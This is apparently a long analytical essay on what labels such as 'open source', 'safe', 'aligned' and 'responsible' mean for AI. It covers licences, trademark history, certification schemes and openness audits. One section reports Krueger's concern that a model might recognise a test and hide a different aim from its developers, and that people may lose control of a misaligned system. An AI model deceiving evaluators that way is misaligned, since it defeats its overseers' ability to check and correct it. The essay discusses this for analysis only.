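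A clause can also address a model's known weakness. IBM had documented a weather model trained only on data from the northeastern United States, and Contractor and colleagues drafted a term that forbids using it to forecast weather anywhere else. This precise restriction is meant to prevent potentially deadly mistakes, such as an inaccurate storm warning.

Many developers have adopted such licences. In September 2022, 209 models on Hugging Face carried a RAIL licence, about 1% of those with any licence. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24%. In the 2025 count, 12.1% of nearly 650,000 licensed models had one, compared with 61.5% for open source licences. If the two counts used the same method, the number of RAIL models nearly doubled while their share halved. Four developers interviewed for the 2024 paper described a conflict between wanting to share their work and worrying about its use.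 All four had already chosen such a licence, so their answers help explain its appeal but don't show how widespread the worry is.

### The reply to use restrictions

Stallman's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* argues that use restrictions do not work and would be wrong even if they did. His example is a licence that forbids torture. Only a state can enforce a licence, and a state that tortures people will ignore it or have the lawsuit dismissed on national security grounds. A clause against something that is already a crime, as fraud is in the United States, adds nothing.

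Stallman also pointed out that developers disagree about ethics. An operating system combines hundreds of components. If one author banned animal experiments, another military use and a third meat processing, users would have to check every component before each task, and Stallman expected most of them to switch to proprietary systems. He also objected in principle to developers having such power over other people, and compared these bans to selling pens with conditions on what the buyer may write.

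Meeker doubted that any lawyer could responsibly tell a client whether it complied with the Hippocratic License, which forbids harming people's well-being in violation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The programming project Lerna barred organisations that worked with the US immigration enforcement agency and named 16 of them, but its maintainer soon withdrew the ban and called its impact "almost 100% negative". Meeker thought public campaigning worked better than such restrictions.

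Defenders of restrictions deny that free software is neutral. In *Heather Meeker on "Ethos Licensing"*, Mitchell (2019) replied to Meeker that free and open licensing is "ethos licensing, too", since it also uses legal terms to promote a view of how people should behave. The blogger mjg59 (2019) warned that free software could splinter if its leaders refused to discuss restrictions, because some people care more about protecting others' life and liberty than about the freedom to use software against them. In *Ethical Licenses Talking Points*, Mitchell argued that when uncertain terms put off large companies, the companies' own purchasing policies are as much to blame as the terms. Many of these policies also ban copyleft licences, which require people who share a modified program to pass on the same freedoms.

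The critics have the better evidence on whether restrictions work. *'Ethical Source'*, a chapter in the researchers' handbook The Turing Way, notes that no court has yet ruled on enforcing these licences. McDuff and colleagues concede that tools for detecting violations are "severely lacking". Even Mitchell (2023), who is sympathetic to ethical licences, wondered in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* whether the wording of one was meant to stop unethical uses or only to express concern about them. But a lack of court cases is weak evidence that the licences don't deter misuse, because misuse that was deterred would never reach a court.

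The question of principle remains a contest in the sense used earlier, because each side gives reasons and ranks real goods differently. A buyer can still get a clear answer as long as licences that limit use have a different name from those that don't. A reader can tell whether a licence limits use by reading it, whatever they think of the limits.

### What "safe" leaves out

In safety engineering, a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm in a stated context. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. Since no system is free from all risk, somebody has to decide how much risk is unacceptable.

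The statement "this model is safe" is neither true nor false until somebody says what the model is for, because the same model with the same error rate can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. McDuff and colleagues give the example of a machine translation system that gets many words wrong. The errors may not matter to someone using it for fun, but they could be dangerous in a medical or legal document.

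The context also has to make clear which harms count. Specialists in nuclear weapons safety do not try to prevent a deliberate, authorised launch. If a model never caused an accident but could help a criminal plan an attack, a developer who followed their usage could call it safe, but one who also counted misuse could not.

Nate Soares of MIRI has given a numerical threshold for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. He counts an AGI as safe if deploying it has at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He takes this standard from Yudkowsky, who argued that almost all the difficulty lies in making an AGI that is not certain to kill everyone.

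Soares reasons that a method good enough to succeed half the time could probably be improved until it almost always succeeded. He also requires the AGI to be powerful enough to end the period in which somebody else might build a deadly one. Without that condition, many weak AI systems would already meet the standard.

Unlike most uses of "safe", Soares's threshold excludes some systems, but it is far weaker than what buyers mean by the word. An AGI with a 49% chance of killing all eight billion people alive would pass, although the expected number of deaths would be nearly four billion. Soares uses the figure to mark where he thinks the hard research problem ends, not to approve products, and he prefers to call his concern alignment.

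His standard also includes no test for whether a system meets it. Nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe by deploying an AGI a thousand times, so experts have to estimate it by reasoning about how the system works. If one expert puts it at 5% and another at 95%, the definition gives them no way to resolve the disagreement.

### Three meanings of "aligned"

Yudkowsky used "AI alignment" for the whole subject of building advanced AI so that running it has good results. Paul Christiano used it more narrowly, to mean that an AI system tries to do what its operator wants. In an online exchange, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about the dangers of AI, blamed much of the confusion on Christiano's use. Dai wanted researchers to return to the broad meaning because it came first.

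Christiano replied that almost nobody's work would fail the broad definition, because most people in AI think their work helps AI turn out well. The definition would include AI ethics, and even work on making systems more capable if that improved the odds of a good future. He said people who adopted it could not complain when others called anything "alignment". He accepted that Yudkowsky's definition was older than he had thought, but did not accept that the field had ever clearly agreed on it. After an earlier discussion with Dai, he had started calling his own meaning "intent alignment".

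Christiano had the stronger argument about which meaning is more useful, whoever was right about the history. Intent alignment at least rules out a model that knows how to do what its operator asks but pursues another aim. A model that tries to translate a prescription correctly but gets the dose wrong is still intent-aligned, because it had the right aim but lacked the skill. Under the broad meaning, the wrong dose counts against its alignment.

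In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger separates intent alignment from value alignment, in which an AI system acts in accordance with someone's values. The difference matters little for a translation tool that waits for instructions, but more for a system that decides by itself what to do next. Krueger fears that people who handed control to such a system might be unable to regain it if the system's values differed from theirs.

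A claim of value alignment also has to specify whose values the model is aligned with. A model that writes a convincing scam letter on request does what its operator wants, but not what the recipient would want. A developer could call this model aligned and a critic could call it misaligned, even if they agreed about everything it did. Informal polls on Twitter suggest that the public is also divided about what "aligned" means, with respondents split about evenly between an AI that does what its owner intends and an AI with good goals.

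### "Aligned" without assurance

Once a label has one meaning, developers still have to show that a model fits it. Krueger calls this the assurance problem and thinks it may be harder than alignment itself. Developers shape a model's goals indirectly, by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, so they then have to work out what goals it has learned.

He illustrates the difference between ability and aim with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from before ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so it did not follow instructions. If a user typed a list of English fruits with their French names and stopped after "Apple", it would supply "Pomme", but it needed further training to translate on request. When that training succeeded, researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want, which is easier to observe than what the models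 are trying to do.

A model that behaves well in a test may be trying to help, or it may have recognised the test and be hiding another aim, so good behaviour is ambiguous evidence of intent alignment. Krueger warns that more capable systems may be able to trick their developers in this way. He writes that when companies call a model aligned, they mean "that it seems that way to them". He adds that all models misbehave sometimes, so the useful question is how aligned a model needs to be, and that nobody knows the answer.

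Krueger judges the companies without examining their evidence case by case, but his distinction applies to any such claim. "Our model is aligned" may describe the model or the developer's confidence in it, and a reader who cannot tell which cannot prove the claim wrong.

### Could anyone fail to be "responsible"?

Organisations usually explain "responsible AI" with a list of principles. Contractor and colleagues cite a survey of 84 sets of guidelines, 73% to 86% of which included principles such as transparency, accountability and fairness. Compliance was voluntary, with no outside enforcement. A company can endorse fairness without saying what result would count as unfair.

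Some statements are testable. The Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI, says people should know if an AI system made a decision affecting them. A bank breaks this rule if it lets software reject loan applications without telling the applicants that software made the decision, and an auditor could prove it by comparing the bank's procedures with its letters to them. The declaration also says nobody should develop AI systems to spread lies, but a developer can meet most of that demand by stating some other purpose.

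A list of testable statements does not define "responsible" until someone specifies how many a company must meet. A licence must meet all ten criteria in the Open Source Definition to count as open source. Lists of responsible AI principles usually set no such minimum, so a company that keeps seven out of ten can still call itself responsible.

Responsible AI Licences come closer to a definition, but they regulate the user and not the model. A developer could train a model carelessly, release it untested and still attach the licence. In an April 2026 statement quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the Free Software Foundation made the related objection that the licences do not require developers to release the training data, code or trained model that users need to control their own computing. The foundation wanted a different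 standard, but it was right that the word "responsible" in the licence's name gives no information about how the developer behaved.

These licences also vary in content. Contractor and colleagues saw an advantage in letting developers set conditions that fit their own view of responsible use. By 2024 McDuff and colleagues, including several of the same people, were warning that too many versions would confuse users and dilute the licences' effect. They designed an online tool that builds a licence from 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. A licence that lacks any of the compulsory clauses clearly fails the tool's standard, but many developers write their licences without using the tool. The engineering association IEEE has since published a standard that may make the wording more uniform. That could give "responsible licence" a firm meaning, but "responsible model" would still need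 a separate definition.

### A claim that outsiders can test

A usable definition names the object it applies to, the threshold that object must reach, the context in which the claim holds, and a check that outsiders can repeat. For open source software, the object is mainly the licence, the threshold is all ten criteria of the Open Source Definition, the context is any use by anyone, and the check is reading the licence.

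Suppose a developer calls its medical chatbot safe. To make the claim testable, it could say that version 3 of the chatbot, when answering adults' questions in English about medicines sold without prescription, recommends more than the maximum dose on the packet in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. Outsiders could then draw a random sample of such conversations and check each answer against the packet. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of finding no failures in 30,000 conversations would be about 5% (0.9999^30,000), so finding none would be good evidence that the rate is lower.

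By the same calculation, the outsiders would need about three million conversations without a failure to support a stricter claim of fewer than one failure in a million. They would have to start again if the developer changed the model or if the sample did not resemble what real customers ask.

The narrower claim is less useful in an advertisement than "safe", and it does not cover children, prescription drugs or fraud, but a hospital can see those gaps and ask about them. A developer that wants to call a model "aligned" can instead make a similar claim about its behaviour, such as how often it continues after an instruction to stop. Tests of this kind would not establish the model's goals, so a developer with no other evidence should report the tests and leave out the word "aligned".

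## Who owns the word: trademarks, certification and law

A published definition does not stop anyone from using the word in another sense. When Bruce Perens and Eric Raymond launched the open source campaign in 1998, they turned to trademark law to keep the term off programs that did not meet its definition.

An ordinary trademark identifies the company a product comes from, so Apple may put its name on good computers and bad ones. A certification mark shows that a product meets the mark owner's standard. Rosen (2001), writing as the OSI's lawyer in *namespace protection compatible with the OSD?*, explained that such a mark can go only on other people's products. The OSI therefore could not certify a program it wrote itself. US law also lets a court cancel a certification mark if its owner refuses it to somebody who meets the standard, which gives some protection to competitors the owner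 would like to shut out.

### The quarrel over the application

Perens applied to register "Open Source" as a certification mark in February 1998. He filed in the name of Software in the Public Interest (SPI), a non-profit that he and two others had incorporated the year before to act for the Debian project. Tech Monitor reported that he paid the fee himself. He had seen "hacker", which programmers called one another, come to mean a computer criminal, and he wanted to prevent "open source" from losing its meaning in the same way.

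Software in the Public Interest's *Future of the 'Open Source' trademark* (1998) gives the board's account of what happened next. On 20 March Perens told Raymond by email that "SPI hereby transfers" its interest in the mark to him. The board had not voted on this, and at least one director learned of the email only months later, when Raymond forwarded it. In August Perens and two other directors resigned, apparently over complaints that they ran SPI behind closed doors. Ian Jackson, the only remaining director, appointed a new board, which could find no minutes or membership records and believed its predecessors still had some of the trademark papers.

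In November Raymond announced the Open Source Initiative (OSI), with Perens as treasurer. The first item in its mission was to own and defend the trademark. The OSI argued that the mark should not belong to an organisation tied to one version of one operating system. SPI's new board wanted it to go to an open and accountable body, preferably one whose members were free software developers. The OSI had no plans to take members because it considered membership associations "too complicated to run". According to SPI, when the two boards met online, Raymond claimed the final say over the mark for himself and rejected the idea of a "public asset".

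SPI asked the public for comments until the end of the year. On 1 December, in *Resolution 1998-12-01.iwj.1* (Software in the Public Interest, 1998), its board declared that Perens and the other former directors had no authority to assign the mark, and required them to list the documents they held within fourteen days. SPI had the stronger argument about the email, since a director cannot usually give away an organisation's property without a vote. But SPI itself seemed to have neglected procedure by keeping no minutes.

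Outsiders could not tell whom to credit as the owner of the "open source" trademark. In March 1999 Apple corrected a press release that had apparently claimed the trademark for Apple. In *Apple claims "Open Source" trademark* (1999), a discussion on SPI's mailing list, one participant complained that the new version no longer treated the term as a trademark, when it should have named SPI as the owner.

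### Too descriptive to own

On 16 June 1999 the Open Source Initiative confirmed that the application had lapsed. Its statement, preserved as *Announcement of "OSI Certified" Open Source Mark* (2007), said there was "virtually no chance" of registration because the phrase was too descriptive. This meant that neither of the two organisations that had fought over the mark for months was likely to get it.

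In *"Open Source" Is Nobody's Property*, Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who drafts software licences, explains the reasoning behind such refusals. Invented words such as Kodak are the easiest marks to protect, he writes, followed by ordinary words with no connection to the product, like Apple for computers, and then words that hint at a quality, like Greyhound for buses. Plain descriptions are the hardest to protect, because other sellers need the same words to describe their own goods. A description can become a trademark only after long use has taught the public to connect it with a single supplier. The OSI's campaign had the opposite effect because it encouraged as many suppliers as possible to use "open source", and Raymond admitted that the OSI was "partly a victim of our own success".

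Christine Peterson chose the phrase "open source" because newcomers would understand it, and for the same reason nobody could own it as a trademark. An invented word would have been easy to register, but promoters would have had to explain it to every listener. "Open" was especially hard to protect because computer companies had been advertising with it for decades. Mitchell quotes someone at a 1991 conference as saying that each supplier used "open" to mean "our products" and "proprietary" to mean "everybody else's products".

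### "OSI Certified"

The OSI offered a new certification mark, "OSI Certified", in place of the trademark. Suppliers could put it on any program released under a licence the OSI had approved. The OSI told buyers to look for the mark and to read the licence themselves if it was missing. For the phrase "open source" on its own, it said, "we must rely on market pressure". According to Tech Monitor, some developers disliked the plan because they were used to settling what counted as open source by arguing on public mailing lists and did not want one organisation to decide. Perens was dismayed because he expected the term to be misused, writing, "Now watch how Open Source gets abused."

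In August 2000 another company applied to register "Open Source" as a trademark. Rosen (2000), in *Open Source Trademark Application*, promised to challenge the application, and the OSI director Russ Nelson expected a lawyer's letter to be enough. Stopping people from misusing the phrase was much harder. Nelson (2000), in *Serious trademark trouble*, wrote that the OSI had given up defending it because the work was "hopeless". His example was an Australian selling a proprietary program as open source. People all over the world were hearing the claim, but an American trademark couldn't be enforced against the seller, who did no business in the United States.

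Suppliers applied the new mark themselves, so the wording of the OSI's rule mattered a great deal. In April 2001 Frank Hecker, whose internal paper had helped persuade Netscape to release its code, found a gap in the rule. It allowed the mark on any distribution that contained an approved licence and met that licence's requirements. One approved licence, the Mozilla Public License, lets a company issue the ready-to-run version of a program under different terms. A company could therefore forbid customers to copy that version, enclose the Mozilla licence and still call the product OSI Certified. Hecker thought Netscape 6 would have qualified if it had not also contained some code with no published source. The same day, Rosen (2001) asked in *Certification Mark* for new wording requiring suppliers to distribute the program itself under an approved licence.

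The "OSI Certified" mark stayed in use for some years. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI Board Meeting Minutes, February 8, 2006* (2006) list five options for dealing with Compiere, a business software maker, one of which was to have it stop using the mark until it submitted its licence for approval. CIO Insight's *The Open Source Initiative Still Lives* (2007) quoted the OSI's purpose as still being to manage its definition through the "OSI Certified" programme, though it said the organisation had lost much of its energy. In the same month, the US trademark office cleared a different mark, "Open Source Initiative Approved License", for registration, according to Dixon's message to the OSI's discussion list, *Use of "open source"* (2007).

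The Open Source Initiative (OSI) trademark page now lists "OSI Approved Open Source License" among its marks, but not "OSI Certified" or "Certified Open Source". Yet its leaflet for sponsors, *OSI Sponsor 2026* (2026), says the OSI enforces a mark called "Certified Open Source". If the OSI's own publications disagree about which marks it has, few buyers can be relying on these marks.

The newer mark applies to licences, whereas "OSI Certified" applied to programs. This takes much less work, because many thousands of programs share a few popular licences, and a licence does not change each time a programmer fixes a bug.

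### How a list did the work of a trademark

By October 1999 the Open Source Initiative had published its first formal list of approved licences. Other organisations began to write the list, or the definition behind it, into their own rules. The Open Source Initiative's *International Authority & Recognition* (2015) collects examples:

- The Australian Capital Territory put the Open Source Definition into its procurement rules in 2003.
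- In 2007 New York's State Board of Elections decided that it could waive the fee for examining a voting system if the supplier's licence met the definition.
- The software company Atlassian gives its products free of charge to open source projects, provided that the OSI has approved their licences.

A later Californian bill would have offered counties up to $16 million in matching funds to develop voting systems if every software component had an OSI-approved licence, according to a summary by the California Assembly Elections and Redistricting Committee.

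These rules make a false label less valuable to the company using it, though they don't stop a company from calling its program whatever it likes. In the earlier example, a false label earned its seller 40 a unit because buyers believed it. A buyer who looks up the licence on a list won't pay extra for a false label, so the seller gains nothing that a penalty would need to offset. This works only for buyers who check, but checking takes a minute, and large buyers can require it in their contracts.

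The references vary widely in strength. *Federal Source Code Policy* (Scott and Rung, 2016) required US government agencies to release at least 20% of their new custom-written code as open source for a three-year trial. The OSI had lobbied for its list of approved licenses to be the standard, as it recounts in *OSI Approved Licenses, a Foundation for Federal Source Code Policy*. The Department of Commerce then wrote in its own policy that open source software is "often distributed under licenses that comply" with the OSI's definition, where "often" leaves room for software that doesn't comply. Many other entries in the OSI's collection are non-binding glossary definitions or links for further reading.

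The Open Source Initiative's list of approved licences costs very little to run. According to the OSI's *2025 annual report*, it spent $1,280 on licence review in 2025, about 0.2% of its programme spending. People debate new licences in public, and the OSI has added a service that lets companies' compliance software check the list automatically. But the OSI lost $462,000 that year on revenue of $667,000, which it called a deliberate use of its reserves. It ended the year with $432,000 in cash, too little to cover another loss of that size.

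More than half of the OSI's revenue came from sponsors, who may include companies with an interest in what "open source" means. Individual members and affiliated organisations elect two-thirds of the board, which limits sponsors' influence. The risk matters more because some governments tie their rules to the OSI's current definition. Legislators in the Australian Capital Territory adopted it "as in force from time to time", so a change by the OSI's board in America could alter procurement rules in Canberra without a vote there.

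### "OSI says"

Mitchell denies that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) has any legal power over the phrase "open source". He found four American trademark registrations belonging to the OSI, all for longer names such as "Open Source Initiative", and the certificate he gives as an example disclaims any exclusive right to the words "open source" alone. He recommends adding "OSI says" to every statement that the OSI defines open source. He admits to an interest, since people have attacked him for calling licences open source without the OSI's approval.

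Mitchell also doubts that the definition reflects what people mean by "open source". Debian's developers wrote the original on a private mailing list, evidently without a lawyer, and the OSI adopted it. Mitchell argues that the OSI cannot prove with its own document that the public shares its meaning. He says it has resisted calls for an independent survey of how developers understand the term, and he suspects it fears the answer. He finds testimonials and name-dropping in the collection of official references, but nothing that gives the OSI power to enforce obedience.

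Mitchell is right about the trademark, and the OSI said much the same in 1999, but he goes too far in dismissing the references. If a rule ties a fee waiver to the OSI's definition, that definition determines who pays the fee, even though the rule gives the OSI no general power over the word. Other laws also still apply without a trademark. Brendan Scott, answering a similar point on the OSI's list in 2007, compared this to a mail-order firm that advertises oranges as lemons. The buyer can sue even though neither word is a trademark, because what matters is whether the word has a meaning. This makes Mitchell's survey more important, since a court deciding whether buyers were deceived would want to know what they had understood the word to mean.

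### "Organic", a word with a statute

Food producers in the United States faced a similar problem with "organic", which states and private certifiers defined differently. Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act in 1990 to set a national standard, and the Department of Agriculture's detailed rules took full effect in 2002. A farmer must keep prohibited substances off the land for three years before selling a crop as organic. A department-accredited certifier reviews the farm's plan and inspects the farm every year. Anyone who knowingly sells food as organic in breach of the rules faces a civil penalty for each violation. Congress first set the maximum at $10,000, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $20,000. Very small producers don't need a certificate but must still follow the rules.

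The Organic Foods Production Act lets the US Department of Agriculture enforce the meaning of "organic" with inspections and fines, which the Open Source Initiative could never do for "open source". Anyone who wants to change the meaning of "organic" therefore has to persuade the government. In 2005 Arthur Harvey, an organic blueberry grower from Maine, won a ruling that the department had broken the Act by allowing synthetic ingredients in processed food labelled organic. Food companies lobbied Congress, which amended the Act within the year to permit those ingredients.

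Growers have also fought for years over hydroponics, in which plants grow in water or containers instead of soil. The department's advisory board recommended against certifying such crops in 2010, but in 2017 it rejected a ban by eight votes to seven. The department continued to allow certification, and a federal appeals court upheld that policy in 2022. Farmers who consider healthy soil the whole point of organic growing see this as capture by large producers. Supporters of certification reply that hydroponic growers avoid the same prohibited pesticides and that the Act does not require soil. Despite this dispute, shoppers can find out what the label permits, and a farm that sprays a banned pesticide still fails certification.

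The label also covers less than many shoppers think. It certifies how a farmer grew the food, not that the food is safer or more nutritious.

### Green claims in the European Union

The EU restricts the use of words such as "green" and "eco-friendly" without defining each one. Directive 2024/825, which member states have had to apply since 27 September 2026, bans traders from making generic environmental claims to consumers unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance relevant to the claim, for example by meeting the standard of the EU's official Ecolabel. A trader without such proof can't call packaging "climate-friendly" but can still make a specific claim, such as that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources, if that is true.

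The directive also bans sustainability labels unless a public authority established them or they are based on a certification scheme. The scheme must publish its requirements, be open on fair terms to every trader who meets them, and withdraw the label from those who stop complying. A third party independent of both the trader and the scheme's owner must monitor compliance. That condition would have ruled out a mark like "OSI Certified", which suppliers awarded to themselves.

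The directive's preamble mentions the word "responsible", which a trader may not justify by environmental performance alone because it also implies something about social matters, such as how a company treats its workers. A "responsible AI" badge shown to European consumers might count as a sustainability label if it promoted the product's social characteristics, although the legislators plainly had other goods in mind. By early December 2026 the rules had applied for only ten weeks, too short for courts to settle how to distinguish a generic claim from a specific one.

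### Who could hold "safe" or "responsible" AI?

"Safe" and "responsible" are even more descriptive than "open source", so no company or charity is likely to get either word as a trademark for AI. A steward could register a longer name, as the OSI did, and license it to developers who met a standard, but the standard would still have to be one that outsiders could check.

The best-known certificate now available is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its work on AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, monitor them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier checks that it does so. The standard sets no maximum rate of dangerous answers,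 and the certifier does not have to test whether a model gives any. Two companies with equally good procedures could both hold the certificate even if one accepted far more risk.

The international rules for certifiers forbid a company to put a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, or to use the mark in any other way that suggests the product itself is certified. Announcements can still give that impression. In January 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported its certificate under the headline "Anthropic achieves ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI". The text made clear that the certificate covered the company's management system, but a customer who read only the headline could easily think that an auditor had examined the models.

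Other schemes apply more directly to the product. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must attach a CE mark to declare that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses the provider does the assessment itself, so the mark adds legal liability but not an independent check. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, includes repeated technical tests of the agent, and the company also arranges insurance for certified products. An insurer that has to pay when a certified product fails has a reason to refuse weak ones. The insurance works like the guarantees Akerlof described, but it covers only the losses named in the policy.

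Any certificate for a model would also have to identify the exact version tested. The Open Source Hardware Association's *OSHW Certification Mark Usage* describes a similar system for open hardware, such as circuit boards with published designs, in which the mark includes a unique identifier for each certified project. Makers certify their own projects, which would not be enough for safety, but buyers can tell which design a certificate covers. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would need a new identifier each time.

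### Do people trust a labelled system more?

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 ordinary users and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the census, about low-stakes and high-stakes uses of AI. Survey participants reported more trust in a system that carried a certification label and more willingness to use it. The effect appeared for both kinds of use and was stronger when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data handling but did less for worries about whether the system worked well.

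However, a later experiment found that seals generally did not raise participants' trust in an AI system, though trust did rise among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024, *In Seal We Trust?*). Differences in design may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, but the later result makes sense, since people have little reason to believe a seal from an institution they don't know.

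Both studies measured how people felt about a system, and a false label can produce the same feeling as a true one. To find out whether labels help, researchers could offer people several systems of known quality, certify some correctly and others wrongly, and count how often the labels led them to pick a better system. If people trusted every seal equally, a lax certifier's seal would earn a developer as much trust as a strict one's, and developers would have good reason to choose the lax certifier.

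## Checking products against the label

Buyers can tell a strict certifier from a lax one only if somebody independently checks the labelled products. Researchers have tried to do this for "open" and "safe" AI. To check openness, they look at whether a developer has published items such as the weights and training data. To check safety, they usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They first have to work out what a good score means.

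### Fourteen features of openness

In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) divided openness into 14 features and audited 46 systems whose makers called them open or open source. Forty of the systems generate text and six generate images.

| Area | Features of a text generator |
|---|---|
| Availability | Training code; training data for the base model; weights of the base model; data for instruction tuning; weights after instruction tuning |
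| Documentation | Notes explaining the code; description of the architecture and training set-up; preprint; peer-reviewed paper; model card; datasheet |
| Access | Installable software package; API; licence |

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a base model, such as GPT-3, to follow requests. A model card is a standard summary of how developers built and tested a model, and a datasheet is a similar summary for a dataset. An API lets other programs send requests to a model.

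Most image generators have no instruction tuning, so Liesenfeld and Dingemanse replaced the two features concerning it with documentation of watermarks and of filters on users' requests. Because the audit measured disclosure rather than safety, a developer could earn full marks for watermark documentation by stating plainly that its images carry no watermark.

The researchers found text generators by searching the web for developers that used "open source" in their marketing, and they accepted only the developers' own material as evidence. Anyone could propose marking a feature open, partial or closed, with a supporting link, and a specialist reviewed each proposal before it went online. The paper reports no test of how often independent reviewers would agree, which matters most for the "partial" marks. However, readers can follow the link behind any mark and dispute it.

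OLMo Instruct, BloomZ and AmberChat ranked highest in the survey. Their developers had published data, code and thorough documentation. For roughly the bottom third of the text generators, developers had released the weights and little else, and some of these models were barely more open than ChatGPT, which the researchers included for comparison. All the large companies in the survey (Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral) were in the lower ranks. Among image generators, only Stable Diffusion stood out. Outsiders could examine its training images, and they found legal problems and disturbing content.

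How many of the labels were false depends on which feature is used to judge openness. Almost half of the text generators look open if downloadable weights are enough, but only a handful do if developers must also publish their instruction-tuning data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse consider judging openness by a single feature one of the most effective methods of open-washing, or calling a product open when it does not meet the standard. A developer can publish a model's weights, the part that outsiders find hardest to interpret, and claim credit for opening the whole model. Being considered open now has legal value too, because the EU's AI Act exempts some openly licensed models from documentation duties.

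### What a total score hides

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse therefore score openness by degree. Each feature earns 1 point if open, 0.5 if partly open and 0 if closed, so the highest possible score is 14.

In a total score, good paperwork can make up for missing data. Suppose that developer A publishes both sets of weights, a description of the architecture, a preprint, a reviewed paper and a model card, and offers a software package and an unrestricted API. It keeps its code and data secret and uses a restrictive licence, so it scores 8. Developer B publishes both sets of weights, both sets of data and well-documented training code under an approved licence, but writes no papers. B scores only 7, even though only B's users can study the training data. If the two data features counted triple, B would lead by 11 to 8.

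Liesenfeld and Dingemanse allow for this and suggest giving data more weight where data matter most. Choosing the weights then requires a judgement about what openness is for, and people who rank its parts differently will choose different weights. The Open Source Definition avoids this problem by requiring a licence to meet all ten criteria, so doing well on one cannot make up for failing another. However, a licence that fails one criterion gets the same verdict as a licence that fails all ten.

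### The index in 2026

The audit has grown into the European Open Source AI Index, a non-profit website run from Radboud University. On 27 August 2026, it listed 123 entries from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, was first. Apertus, from a Swiss public consortium, was second, followed by BloomZ and OLMo.

BloomZ is not open source, because its weights come under a Responsible AI Licence. It still ranks third because the licence is one feature among many. The 2024 audit gave full marks for such a licence, but the index's current rules, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *main-database*, accept only licences that the OSI has approved.

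Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, ranked last. Dingemanse (2025) found that Proton advertised Lumo's code as "fully open source" and said the assistant relied on open source language models, without naming them. MiniMax's M2.5 ranked 114th; it is an earlier relative of M2.7, whose licence bars business use. But another MiniMax model, SynLogic, ranked 46th, and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper ranked 20th, so a company's name is a poor guide to how open a model is.

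Exact positions mean little. Long stretches of the list run in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests that many models are tied and that a small change in score can move one many places. Alibaba's Qwen fell from 67th in the December 2025 version to 118th eight months later. The index follows the latest release of each model family, and Qwen's entry, which used to name its base model, now lists it as "unspecified". Newer Qwen models may therefore disclose less, but the index's features may also have changed, since the website's filters now cover 12 features and leave out the software package and the API.

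Other organisations have begun similar checks. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched its own openness index and also rated OLMo highly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the OSI's definition of open source AI requires. Those sixteen are not the whole field, and the report's introduction praises a Swiss national model whose developers published weights, data and training code.

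According to DataEthics.eu, Mistral now calls its models "open weight", and OLMo's developer tried "open source" and "open weight" before settling on "fully open". DataEthics.eu does not establish that the audits caused these changes in wording, but the narrower terms are more informative for users.

These audits cover only products that carry the label, so judging whether it has lost its meaning also requires a comparison with products that don't. ChatGPT and other closed models would fail every one of these standards, while most labelled models at least offer their weights and a few pass the strictest standard. "Open" is therefore still informative about AI models, though a buyer who assumes it includes the training data will usually be wrong.

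### Licences on 20,000 "open" models

Auditing 14 features takes hours of reading for each model, and Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. Gabriel Toscano, a public policy student at Duke University working with the OSI, used a quicker method for *open source ai discovery*. A program collected the descriptive records of every Hugging Face model whose name or record contained the word "open", and counted the licences. The data, from autumn 2025, cover 20,069 models.

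| Licence | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 58% |
| Apache 2.0 (OSI-approved) | 23.4% |
| MIT (OSI-approved) | 5.4% |
| Four versions of Meta's Llama licence | 3.2% |
| All others | about 10% |

The most common problem was a missing licence rather than a restrictive one. Without a licence, users are not allowed to copy or change a model, whatever its name suggests. Some developers may simply have left the licence field blank. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025) summarises a conference talk in which Toscano proposed that Hugging Face require developers to choose a licence when they upload a model. That would remove the doubt with almost no effort.

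About 69% of models with a known licence used Apache 2.0 or MIT, but this count gives a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as a company's best model. Toscano also collected 2,028 models from well-known AI developers, and 61% of these had one of the two licences. The companies tended to use them for small or old models and to write their own for their flagship models. Alibaba's licence for some Qwen models, for example, requires a company to ask for permission if its product has more than 100 million monthly users. The licence for xAI's Grok 2 forbids using the model's output to train most other AI models.

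Downloads are also concentrated in a small number of models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads. Half of the ten most-used open models had an OSI-approved licence. A count weighted by downloads would better reflect what users receive than a count of models.

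Toscano's survey works well for finding labels that fail on the licence alone, a check that a program can do in seconds. It cannot settle which models are truly open, and Toscano did not set out to judge that. As he acknowledged, a search for "open" picks up models that make no claim to openness. An approved licence also covers only what the developer has released, so a model under Apache 2.0 can still come without its data or training code.

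### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

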